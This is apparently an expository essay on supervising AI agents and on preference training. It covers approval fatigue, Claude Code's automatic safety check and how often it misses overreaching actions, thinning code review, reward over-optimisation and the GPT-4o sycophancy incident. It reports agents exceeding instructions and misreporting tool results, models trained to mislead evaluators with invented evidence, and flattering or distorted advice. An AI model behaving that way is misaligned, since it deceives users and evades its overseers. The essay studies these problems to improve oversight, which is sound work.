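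Supervising a series of actions is harder than checking a single answer. If each action had a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a run of 100 actions would contain at least one mistake 63% of the time. An early mistake can also spoil later steps that look reasonable on their own. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) add in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents produce plans, commands and results faster than people can read them, and sometimes misreport what a tool returned. The developer also wants the till program finished, which conflicts with her duty to stop the work whenever a step looks doubtful.

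### How often users approve

Anthropic has published detailed figures on how people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code. The company has a commercial interest in showing that people can safely leave the agent running.

By default, Claude Code originally asked for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. It says the constant clicking led to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an approval rate of 97%.

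A high approval rate does not prove that people are tired or careless. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of them. Users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, so they do not approve everything. But a developer may reject a plan because she prefers another approach, while she has little reason to object to a request to run the tests.

Many users also got rid of the requests. According to Anthropic, 62% had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (instructions typed to the operating system), and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. By June 2026 nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without a request, and many of these rules were so broad that they allowed almost anything. These users changed the agent's autonomy themselves,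 whereas Feng and colleagues treat it as a decision for the agent's developers.

People became more likely to let AI agents act without approving each step as they gained experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which in Baum and Laux's terms is a move from in the loop to on the loop.

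This is plausible, since the most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to correct the agent or supply missing technical context. But the number of interruptions doesn't tell us about the mistakes that nobody interrupted. People who reach 750 sessions have also chosen to keep using the product, and they may have trusted it more from the start than those who stopped.

The agent can also stop and ask. On complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 11% of stops were to get approval for an action. As with the bakery's camera, such questions help only if the machine can identify its doubtful cases. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may ask at the wrong moments and that Claude classified the sessions for the study.

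The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A developer who returns after 45 minutes has much more to catch up on before she can judge the next request.

### Replacing requests with an automatic check

Anthropic introduced "auto mode" so that users would not have to choose between constant approval requests and no checks. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project freely, because the user can undo these edits. A second model checks most other actions before they take effect. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to persuade it to approve an action. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, approval requests go to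 the user again.

In one incident from Anthropic's log, a user typed "cancel my job", and the agent found the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it might have belonged to somebody else. The check has to catch cases like this, where an ordinary command is dangerous only because the user did not name its target.

In an early test on 10,000 actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff, the check blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the miss rate runs from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to let an agent overwrite the project's history.

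Anthropic later compared the check with people. A research firm hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not on what. The published totals show how often the testers and the check caught the same commands.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it |
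|---|---|---|
| Tester refused the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the check blocked 89.0%. Using both would have raised the share stopped only to 89.6%. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue among users of agents, though the testers who answered that many requests may have been less careful from the start.

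The testers had nothing to lose, so a developer guarding her own sales database might read more carefully. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which suits an automatic check. A developer may do better on a command that is dangerous only because of something she knows about the shop. Anthropic does not report how often testers refused harmless commands, so readers cannot calculate their false override rate or compare it with the check's.

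Evidence from real work supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. Users chose the mode themselves, so they may have used the two modes for different work, and a model graded the harm. In a separate test by the safety company Apollo Research, the check missed 12% of artificial attacks before it was improved and 7% afterwards.

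In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers. It still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. Cursor, which sells a rival coding tool, reports that about 7% of chats in its automatic mode lead to at least one interruption. This figure reflects how rarely the tool interrupts its users, but doesn't measure how many dangerous actions it lets through.

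### Reviewing the finished code

A developer who lets an agent run freely can still have somebody review the code before merging it. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. They analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In April 2026, the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests, 2.09 times the early 2025 figure of 21.2.

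AI may not have caused all of this increase, because developers chose when and how much to use it. The researchers also compared how each developer's output changed after they adopted AI with how colleagues' output changed over the same months, and estimated an increase of 1.46 times.

The share of pull requests that the company merged fell slightly, from 91% to 85%, as did the share that undid earlier changes (reverts). But people were reviewing much less of the code.

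| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests at the company grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. Reviewers commented on more pull requests than before but could not keep pace. For every 100 pull requests the company used to handle, 39 had a written comment and 11 had no human review. It now handles 310, of which about 65 have a written comment and about 99 have no human review.

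Stable merge and revert rates do not show that review still works. If reviewers become less strict, they merge more bad code and the merge rate stays high. A revert happens only if somebody notices a fault and undoes the whole change, so the revert rate misses faults that developers repair with new code and faults that make the program harder to maintain for years. He et al. also looked for bug fixes in the two weeks after each merge and found no sign of a rise after AI-written changes, but could not tell which fix belonged to which change. They conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but that they cannot rule out slower harm.

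The fall in written comments doesn't prove careless reviewing either, because a reviewer may read a change closely, find nothing wrong and approve it without comment. To learn how many faults reviewers catch, the company would have to plant some, as the bakery did with its mouldy loaves.

Other studies disagree about whether reviewers treat agents' code differently. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and finds that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no traces of AI. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. The gap disappeared in results weighted by contributor, which suggests that it came mainly from a few people who submit many pull requests.

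According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the typical project merges almost no changes without review, whether a person or an agent wrote them. Projects that do skip reviews merged 69% of agents' changes to tests without review, 41% of their refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and 25% of their bug fixes. They merged between 8% and 14% of each type of change by people without review. The paper suggests that projects were deciding what to review by how risky it seemed.

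Saving effort on tests is risky, however, because developers rely on them to judge everything else. Mitchell and colleagues cite research by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests, and that an agent would do what its plan described. Suppose the supermarket's agent writes a program that records a product as sold out when the stock count reaches zero, and a test to confirm this. The program passes, but if somebody drops the last four loaves and nobody deducts them, the count stays at four while the shelf is empty. The agent has made the same mistake in the program and the test, so only a person who reads one of them and knows the shop would find it.

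The speed of a review is a poor measure of its quality. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects merged agents' pull requests faster on average than people's, although those from four of the five agents attracted more comments. By contrast, a study by He and colleagues at their own company found that AI-written changes took about 20% longer from first human review to merging than other changes by the same author in the same month, after allowing for size. The agents in the first study may have received smaller and better-defined tasks.

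*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI were closed without explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got theirs approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. A quick merge may therefore mean that the change was simple or that nobody looked at it.

More code also doesn't necessarily mean more useful software. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and new features and bug fixes made up a larger share of the total. This suggests that developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. But the researchers did not measure how much the added code accomplished.

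### Whether supervising agents weakens the supervisor

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem gets worse with use because "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents can fail in ways that nobody anticipated in testing, so people have to supervise them as they work. This means reading a stream of mostly routine steps, which encourages quick, habitual approval. The agent also does the work that would have kept the supervisor's skills and knowledge of the project fresh, so the supervisor becomes less able to spot mistakes while handing over more of the work. Mitchell and colleagues add that if developers train agents on approvals from tired users, the agents may learn to produce whatever tired users approve.

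Much of this applies Bainbridge's argument about automated plants to a user who never took a job as an operator. The paper answers three objections.

One objection is that the harm is small and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent acts, and the person has to authorise each step while keeping track of the whole plan. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to adapt. This is a good reason not to rely on adaptation, but Anthropic's figures on interruptions suggest that some users change how they supervise as they gain experience.

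Another objection is that better explanations and records of the agent's actions will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, and several of their proposals are tools of this kind. But an explanation can be wrong, and these tools don't relieve the fatigue of approving actions for hours, which may stop a person from reading the explanation.

Some people expect developers to make agents reliable enough to work without supervision. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated such reliability and that regulations already require oversight. They also doubt that training agents on users' preferences will achieve this, because people tend to prefer fluent and agreeable answers even when such answers make them less critical.

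The argument combines short-term and long-term effects. Attention can fade within an hour and recover after a break, while losing the ability to write or judge code would take much longer and would need practice to reverse. Anthropic's experiment with testers supports the claim about attention. Mitchell and colleagues base their claim of lasting harm from agents on users' own accounts and on research into other tasks, such as a brain-activity study of people writing essays with a chatbot. They also cite the Polish colonoscopy study, whose result later research has not confirmed.

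Researchers could directly test whether supervising agents causes lasting harm by following developers for months, planting faults in the agents' work at intervals and comparing the results with those of similar developers who used agents less. Such a study should be practical, since Anthropic reports that people who use Claude Code now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Without one, the claim of lasting harm is a reasonable hypothesis.

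### Asking for less attention

Mitchell and colleagues list many remedies, including breaks, rotation and regular work without AI. Four others change what the agent shows the user, and each requires her attention at a different time.

| Remedy | When it needs her attention | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Limits set in advance | Before the work starts | Harm that nobody foresaw |
| Approval only for consequential actions | At a few moments during the work | Serious actions that look routine |
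| Batch review | After each finished part of the work | Damage done before the review |
| Automated checks first | When a check flags something | Whatever the check fails to flag |

The supermarket's developer could give the agent a copy of the sales database instead of access to the live one. This takes a few minutes and still protects the live database at five o'clock, when she is tired. But this precaution doesn't show whether the agent has understood what "sold out" means.

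She could require the agent to get her approval only for actions she cannot undo. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions by its customers' agents, Claude classified only 0.8% as irreversible. If her agent's work is similar, she would get about one request for every 125 actions and would have time to read each one properly. Deciding which actions are irreversible is difficult, though. Deleting a file, for example, is serious only if there is no backup, and the agent may not have that information.

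Batch review lets a reviewer judge related changes together. If an agent edits a till program, its database and its tests, she is more likely to notice that all three rest on the same wrong idea if she reads them side by side than if she approves them one at a time. However, batch review suits only work she can still undo, and a very large batch may take more concentration than she has left.

Automated checks can change the mix of cases that reach a human reviewer. Suppose one action in a thousand is dangerous, and a check has the error rates from Anthropic's early test. Of 10,000 actions, it would flag about 48, including about 8 of the 10 dangerous ones. The reviewer would not see the other two. About one in six of the flagged actions should then be refused, compared with one in a thousand before. People find more of what they are looking for when it is more common, so she might also catch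 a larger share of the dangerous actions she sees.

These remedies work best together, because each covers a gap in another. Limits can protect the live database, a check can filter the remaining actions, and a batch review can test whether the finished program does what the shop needs. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking whether reviewers spend less time on each decision while approving just as much. They warn that this is workplace surveillance, and that a manager could use the data to judge staff rather than to improve oversight.

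*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which people with relevant expertise had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Participants often tried to check every answer, but found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to work out where the AI tended to go wrong, or to concentrate on borderline cases.

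The eight tutors in the three-month study by Faas and colleagues had a similar experience with the learning assistant's conversations. In week nine, the researchers added several features to the tutors' screen. Tutors particularly liked a filter that let them choose which conversations to review, for example by length, and a page where they could discuss interesting ones with each other. They also asked for a way to group similar conversations and comment once on the whole group.

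The filter made the work less dull, but the study did not measure how many of the assistant's errors the tutors found, and tutors had the new features for only about three weeks. Tutors who choose the most interesting conversations may overlook a common mistake in the boring ones, so a course would still need them to review a random sample.

The tutors also disagreed about what counted as an error. One noticed that their criticism of the assistant in one conversation contradicted what they wanted in another, and several asked for a common standard. Faas and colleagues conclude that a better screen can display such a standard and show tutors where their judgements differ, but that the people running the course must set the standard.

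## When the machine is optimised on people's judgements

The statistics tutors checked the learning assistant, and the lecturer used some of their comments to update it. Chatbot developers do this on a much larger scale. They collect people's choices between answers and train the machine to write answers that people would choose. People's judgements, including mistaken ones, then become the machine's objective.

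### From comparisons to a score

Suppose a customer asks the assistant on the supermarket's website whether she can cut the mould off a loaf and eat the rest. Answer A praises her for not wasting food and tells her to go ahead. Answer B tells her to throw the loaf away, because mould spreads through soft bread where she can't see it. In preference training, also known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people read many such pairs and pick the answer they prefer.

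Engineers then fit a second model, called the reward model, which gives each answer a score, r. They assume that the scores predict people's choices by this formula:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If the scores are equal, people should choose A half the time. If A scores 1 higher, they should choose it 73% of the time, and if it scores 2 higher, 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make people's choices as probable as possible. If 73 out of 100 people chose A, the best-fitting gap is about 1. The model learns from thousands of pairs and then has to score answers that nobody has compared.

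The formula has no term for whether an answer is right. If most people like answer A, it gets the higher score, even though it could make the customer ill.

In the last step, engineers train the language model itself. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model writes responses to a prompt, the company rates them with its reward signals, and training makes the higher-rated responses more likely. Engineers often subtract a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with:

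objective = average score − β × distance from the starting model

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how differently two models spread probability over possible answers. A small β lets the model move further to get a high score.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three measures that this process can confuse: what developers really want, such as a correct answer; the rating that people give, often in a hurry; and the reward model's prediction of that rating. Training raises the predicted rating, so it can go wrong where the reward model mispredicts people's ratings and where people misjudge the answer.

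### Why stronger optimisation exposes errors

The simplest way to optimise against ratings is to write many answers and keep the one with the highest rating. Suppose each rating is the answer's true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a standard normal distribution, so each averages zero. The ratings then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.51 on average, so the best-rated of 100 answers has an expected rating of 1.41 × 2.51, or about 3.55. Quality and error have the same variance, so each accounts for half of that expected rating.

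| Answers to choose from | Expected rating of the winner | Its expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 |

The more answers there are to choose from, the more the winner's rating overstates its quality. Someone who could see quality directly would choose an answer with an expected quality of 2.51 from the same 100. More careful judges would get closer to that. If they halved the typical size of their errors, quality would account for 80% of the winning rating, and the best-rated answer would have an expected quality of 2.24.

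Quality still rises in every row. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that independent errors of this kind waste some of the optimisation but cannot make quality fall. Quality falls only if something else happens, such as the machine finding ways to increase the error itself.

Suppose the supermarket's assistant can learn to check its facts, which adds 1 to both the quality and the rating of its answers. It can also learn to add reassuring sentences. Each one adds 0.5 to the judges' error but takes 0.2 off quality, because it crowds out a warning, so the rating rises by 0.3. If the assistant checks its facts and adds five reassuring sentences, its rating rises by 2.5 but its quality is unchanged. With ten sentences, its rating rises by 4 and its quality falls by 1. Training on ratings would favour the version with ten sentences.

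*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the range in which raising the measured reward strictly lowers the true reward. By that definition, the independent errors in the table never cause over-optimisation, but the reassuring sentences do.

### Measuring over-optimisation

Measuring this effect with human judgements was too expensive, so Gao and his co-authors used a large reward model in place of people and called its scores the "gold" standard. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train smaller reward models. They then optimised language models against the smaller models' scores and tracked how the gold score changed.

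The gold score rose at first and then fell, both when they picked the best of many answers and when they used reinforcement learning. For the first method, with d as the square root of the KL distance from the starting model, the curve was close to

gold score = d × (α − βd)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the reward model, and this β is unrelated to the penalty above. The curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues proposed the formula after testing up to 1,000 answers per question, and it later predicted the results for up to 60,000.

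Choosing the best of several answers moves a model only slowly along this curve. If quality peaked when choosing from 100 answers, the whole gain would be lost only when choosing from about five million. Reinforcement learning can go further because each step starts from the model the last step produced.

Larger reward models and more comparisons improved gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. The penalty for distance did not improve the gold score at any given distance and acted much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. To know when to stop, an engineer needs a measure of quality other than the score she is optimising.

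Newer methods train the language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model, but over-optimisation still occurs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts as the standard and found that a similar curve fitted the results. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as an answer's length. Correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse, so removing one known error from the ratings may not be enough.

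Both experiments used a model in place of human judges. They show what happens when a machine exploits the difference between a score and the judge that the score imitates, but they cannot show whether the machine would also fool a person.

### Whether training makes people worse judges

Wen and colleagues tested this with human evaluators. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, and asked the evaluators to judge the models' responses to 250 questions for each task, before and after preference training. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes for each answer about a passage, and ten students had ten minutes for each program. The researchers paid both groups more for correct verdicts.

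| Task and source of the reward | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs judged correct before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved more of the trained model's outputs, but these were hardly any more accurate. The students caught about 70% of the model's wrong programs before the training and 52% afterwards, although they spent slightly longer on each program and wrote a few more tests. The trained model's programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students thought of. In the question task, the trained model backed wrong answers with invented evidence that people found more convincing. When the researchers trained a model on true correctness instead,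 its accuracy improved and its wrong outputs misled people far less often.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that errors in the set-up may have caused much of this. The reward model was not given the passage, so it could reward answers only for sounding correct. The language model was given so little of each passage that 86–88% of the questions were impossible to answer. About a third of the programming problems were also missing part of their text.

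Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two question-answering settings with a newer model, full passages and a few smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and it no longer fell as the reward increased. They attribute the original result to the missing text. But when they cut the passages again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance without falling as the reward increased, so the choice of model, or the way they prompted it, must have mattered too.

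They did not repeat the human part of the study or the other two settings, and they accept that training on human feedback can reward a model for misleading people. Wen's percentages are therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary preference training misleads people. They are more relevant where judges lack the information to check an answer, as in many workplaces. For example, a manager who approves a report without opening the spreadsheet behind it can reward it only for sounding convincing.

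### Flattery

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment is that this and other changes, each of which had looked good alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company did not publish an experiment that separated the effects of the changes. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

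OpenAI released the update with this problem because its checks had the same fault as the training. It had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But that trial also relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences and patterns of use, so it was likely to favour the same flattering answers. The engineers' check of the bread forecasts had the same weakness, because it used the tills that had supplied the data. Some expert testers reported that OpenAI's model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response.

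A user's thumbs-up also differs from a paid rater's judgement because the user may be rating an answer about herself, and she usually rates it before she knows how the advice turned out. Mitchell and colleagues cite research by Cheng and colleagues in which chatbots endorsed users' behaviour more often than people judging the same situations did, yet users preferred and trusted the more sycophantic chatbots. They also cite a study by Sharma and colleagues of real conversations with Claude. In some, users' beliefs, values or actions became less well matched to reality, but the users rated these conversations favourably, so they would have counted as successes if judged by user satisfaction.

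Raters' general preference for agreement is weaker than these examples suggest. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three datasets in which people chose between answers. The researchers worked at Meta, which trains chatbots. They had a language model grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. In a check of 299 cases, the model's grades matched the researchers' majority verdict 92% of the time.

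| Collection | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers choose the more helpful answer) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (the public votes on a website) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right. When the user made an invalid moral claim or misjudged a dispute with someone, the collections differed widely. More agreeable answers had an advantage of 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but a disadvantage of 2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter.

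Even so, a weak preference can produce a strong habit. In HH-RLHF, when two answers differed in agreeableness, people chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of about 0.36. If training finds the best balance between score and distance from the starting model, it changes the odds of an agreeable answer as follows:

new odds = old odds × exp(score gap / β)

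If the model began by giving agreeing and disagreeing answers equally often, and the answers were otherwise equally good, training with β = 1 would make it agree 59% of the time, like the raters. With β = 0.1 it would agree 97% of the time. In practice the reward model also scores other qualities, including signs of accuracy, which can favour disagreeing answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this kind of shift for a narrower form of sycophancy, in which a model endorses a false belief the user has revealed.

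Agreement can also increase without further training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user just before her question, 14 models agreed inappropriately more often, by an average of 7 percentage points. Better ratings alone would not remove that effect.

### Approval logs as training data

Many firms already have a large store of human judgements in their records of what staff approved. Suppose the supermarket uses a machine to match suppliers' invoices to deliveries, and clerks accept or reject each match. The machine is right 90% of the time. The clerks reject 10% of its wrong matches and 1% of its right ones.

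| Of 10,000 matches | Clerk accepts | Clerk rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 right | 8,910 | 90 |
| 1,000 wrong | 900 | 100 |

In the log, 98.1% of the matches are accepted. If engineers treat acceptance as proof that a match was right, 900 of the machine's 1,000 mistakes become examples of good work. The rejections are misleading too, since almost half of the rejected matches were right.

If the firm knows the clerks' correction rate, c, and false override rate, f, it can estimate the machine's error rate from the log:

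machine's error rate = (share rejected − f) / (c − f)

With the figures above, this is (1.9% − 1%) / (10% − 1%), or 10%. But the estimate is sensitive to errors in f. If the firm wrongly believed that f was 1.5%, it would put the machine's error rate at only 4.7%. The formula also doesn't show which 900 accepted matches were wrong, so the firm can't use it to correct the training data.

Training the machine on the log can make the log even less reliable. Suppose the engineers retrain the machine to maximise acceptance, and it learns to produce matches that look tidy. Its accuracy falls to 85%, but the clerks now reject only 2% of its mistakes. Acceptance rises from 98.1% to about 98.9%, and the engineers would probably conclude that the machine had improved.

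Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an agent trained on tired users' approvals may learn to write confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, and perhaps learn which failures its users tend to miss. Rewarding approval could be enough to produce this behaviour, without any intention to exhaust anyone. This is a hypothesis, and they offer no experiment that follows an agent through the whole cycle.

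### What a pricing algorithm learns from overrides

An override gives the algorithm more information than a rejection, because it often changes what happens next. If a manager replaces the algorithm's price with her own, customers respond to the new price, and the algorithm gets sales data for a price it might never have tried. Short experiments like Zalando's mostly measure the immediate effect on profit.

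Suppose the supermarket buys honey at £2 a jar and an algorithm sets the price at £4, at which the shop sells 100 jars a day. After a month at £4, the algorithm has no evidence of how sales depend on price. The manager then charges £3 for a day and sells 120 jars. The shop earns £120 instead of £200, so her override loses £80. But the algorithm can now estimate that each £1 increase in price reduces daily sales by 20 jars. If that holds at higher prices, the most profitable price is £5.50, at which the shop would sell 70 jars and earn £245 a day.

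If she does this on the first of 60 days, the shop loses £80 that day and gains £45 on each of the other 59, a net gain of £2,575. If she waits until the last day, the shop only loses £80. Real sales vary from day to day, so she might need a week at £3. That would cost £560, which the shop would take about 13 days at the better price to recover. An override meant to teach the algorithm something therefore has to come early enough for it to use what it learns.

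*Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026), from the consulting firm CRA, summarises a theoretical study by Liting Chen, Maxime Cohen, Sentao Miao and Yining Wang that reaches the same conclusion. Early overrides are valuable because they improve what the algorithm learns, and later ones are most valuable when they correct its mistakes. For example, if the manager heard on the last day that a rival shop had run out of honey, she could usefully raise the price even though the algorithm had no time to learn from it. The study also finds that a manager and an algorithm together can do better than either alone, but only if her judgement is not too biased and differs enough from the algorithm's to teach it something. A manager who accepts £4 every day gives the algorithm no new prices to learn from.

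Research on systems that learn by trial and error supports giving people more influence at the start. *HR-Bandit* (2024) points out that a system that starts with no knowledge may recommend poor treatments for its first patients, even though their doctors already have useful knowledge. *MixUCB* proposes a system that relies on people less as its uncertainty falls.

Overrides can also prevent learning. *Human-in-the-Loop Contextual Bandits for Short-Term Rental Dynamic Pricing* (2026) models an owner who either accepts a recommended price or charges her own, with a probability of acceptance that depends on the circumstances. If the manager always refuses prices above £5, the honey algorithm will never get data on sales at £5.50, however often it recommends that price. The log also has to record the price customers actually paid. Otherwise, when the manager charges a different price, the algorithm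 will learn from false data that credits the day's sales to the price it recommended.

Managers do not choose at random when to override, and this can make an algorithm's estimates wrong even when the records are accurate. Suppose the honey manager charges £5 on market days, when the shop can sell 40 more jars at any price. She sells 120 jars at £5, compared with 100 at £4 on ordinary days. An algorithm with no record of market days would estimate that a higher price increases sales. To avoid this, the shop could record market days, or occasionally choose at random between the manager's price and the algorithm's.

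A manager's response to a recommendation may reveal what she knows about demand. *Demand Estimation Using Managerial Responses to Automated Price Recommendations* uses hotel managers' responses to estimate how demand depends on price. Its estimates agreed with those from a second statistical method applied to the combined data. The shop might learn something similar from the days when its manager refuses a recommendation.

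More data does not correct every fault in an algorithm, so some late overrides remain useful. In *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge*, Chen, Hu and Li (2022) analyse a manager who lets an algorithm set prices but limits them. In their example, the algorithm recommends $5.10 for a gallon of petrol, and the manager caps it at $5.00 because the station around the corner charges $4.80. They show that if the algorithm keeps improving with more data and the manager's limit does not, the limit usually adds nothing eventually. It can still help if the algorithm lacks competitors' prices, assumes the wrong relationship between price and demand, or learns from corrupted records.

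An adviser that learns how people respond to its recommendations may also get better results by distorting them. *On the strategic interaction of AI advisors and human managers* finds this in data on hotel prices. Changing a price takes effort, so managers may ignore small recommended changes. Suppose the best price for a room is £110, the manager is charging £100, and she acts only on changes of at least £15. She would ignore a recommendation of £110 but accept one of £115, which would leave her £5 above the best price instead of £10 below it. The log would record an accepted recommendation. The paper estimates that letting the adviser set prices would raise revenue, even though hotels would lose the benefit of their managers' knowledge. That estimate depends on its model of how managers decide.

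### Checking the judges

The most direct remedy is to compare a sample of outputs with the truth, using information that played no part in the training. The supermarket could take 200 accepted invoice matches at random and check them against the delivery notes. It would expect to find about 18 mistakes, an error rate of 9%, with a 95% interval from about 6% to 14%. That is precise enough to show that accuracy is below the 98.1% acceptance rate. The sample has to include accepted matches because they contain 900 of the 1,000 mistakes, and a firm that investigates only rejections and complaints would miss most of them.

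Wen's experiment supports this remedy, since training on true correctness raised accuracy. But correct answers take a lot of work to produce, and for many chatbot questions nobody can write one down. A developer could still follow up with a sample of users weeks later, when they know more about how the advice worked out. Once engineers start training on the audited cases, they also need new cases for testing, because training can raise the score on the audited ones without improving the advice.

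Where there is no outcome to measure, experts can spend more time examining outputs than ordinary raters have. OpenAI's expert testers noticed something wrong with GPT-4o even though the company's figures looked good. OpenAI now says it will block a release over such concerns even if user tests are favourable. One success does not show how reliable such testers are, because OpenAI has not published how often they had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. Wen and colleagues also warn that a few spot checks may fail, since plausible answers can mislead developers too.

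Experts can also audit the ratings before training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend recruiting a more representative group of raters and checking the mix of examples so that the data do not reward agreement where users need correcting. The low preference for agreement in Community Alignment is encouraging, but that collection differed from the others in its questions and answers as well as its raters. A trial that gave the same pairs of answers to different groups of raters would show how much the choice of group matters.

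Mitchell and colleagues suggest comparing an agent's summary of its work with the raw log of its actions, and checking whether its reports become more confident or easier to skim as users tire. The comparison with the log could catch false reports even when the user isn't paying attention. The check on style is new and untested, and a report can be easy to skim because it is well written.

AI can help people evaluate outputs they would struggle to check alone. It can break a task into parts, write tests for a program, criticise an answer, or argue one side of a debate before a human judge. Better tests might have exposed some of the programs that fooled the students in Wen's study. But Wen and colleagues found that few studies had tested these methods on subtle, misleading errors.

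An AI judge can also introduce its own errors. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with AI judges whose instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. After 1,000 steps, it agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models trained with instructions that played down the same values. The researchers had picked values likely to encourage flattery, and values picked at random had effects in both directions. The experiment therefore shows that AI judges can introduce such errors, but doesn't measure how often they do.

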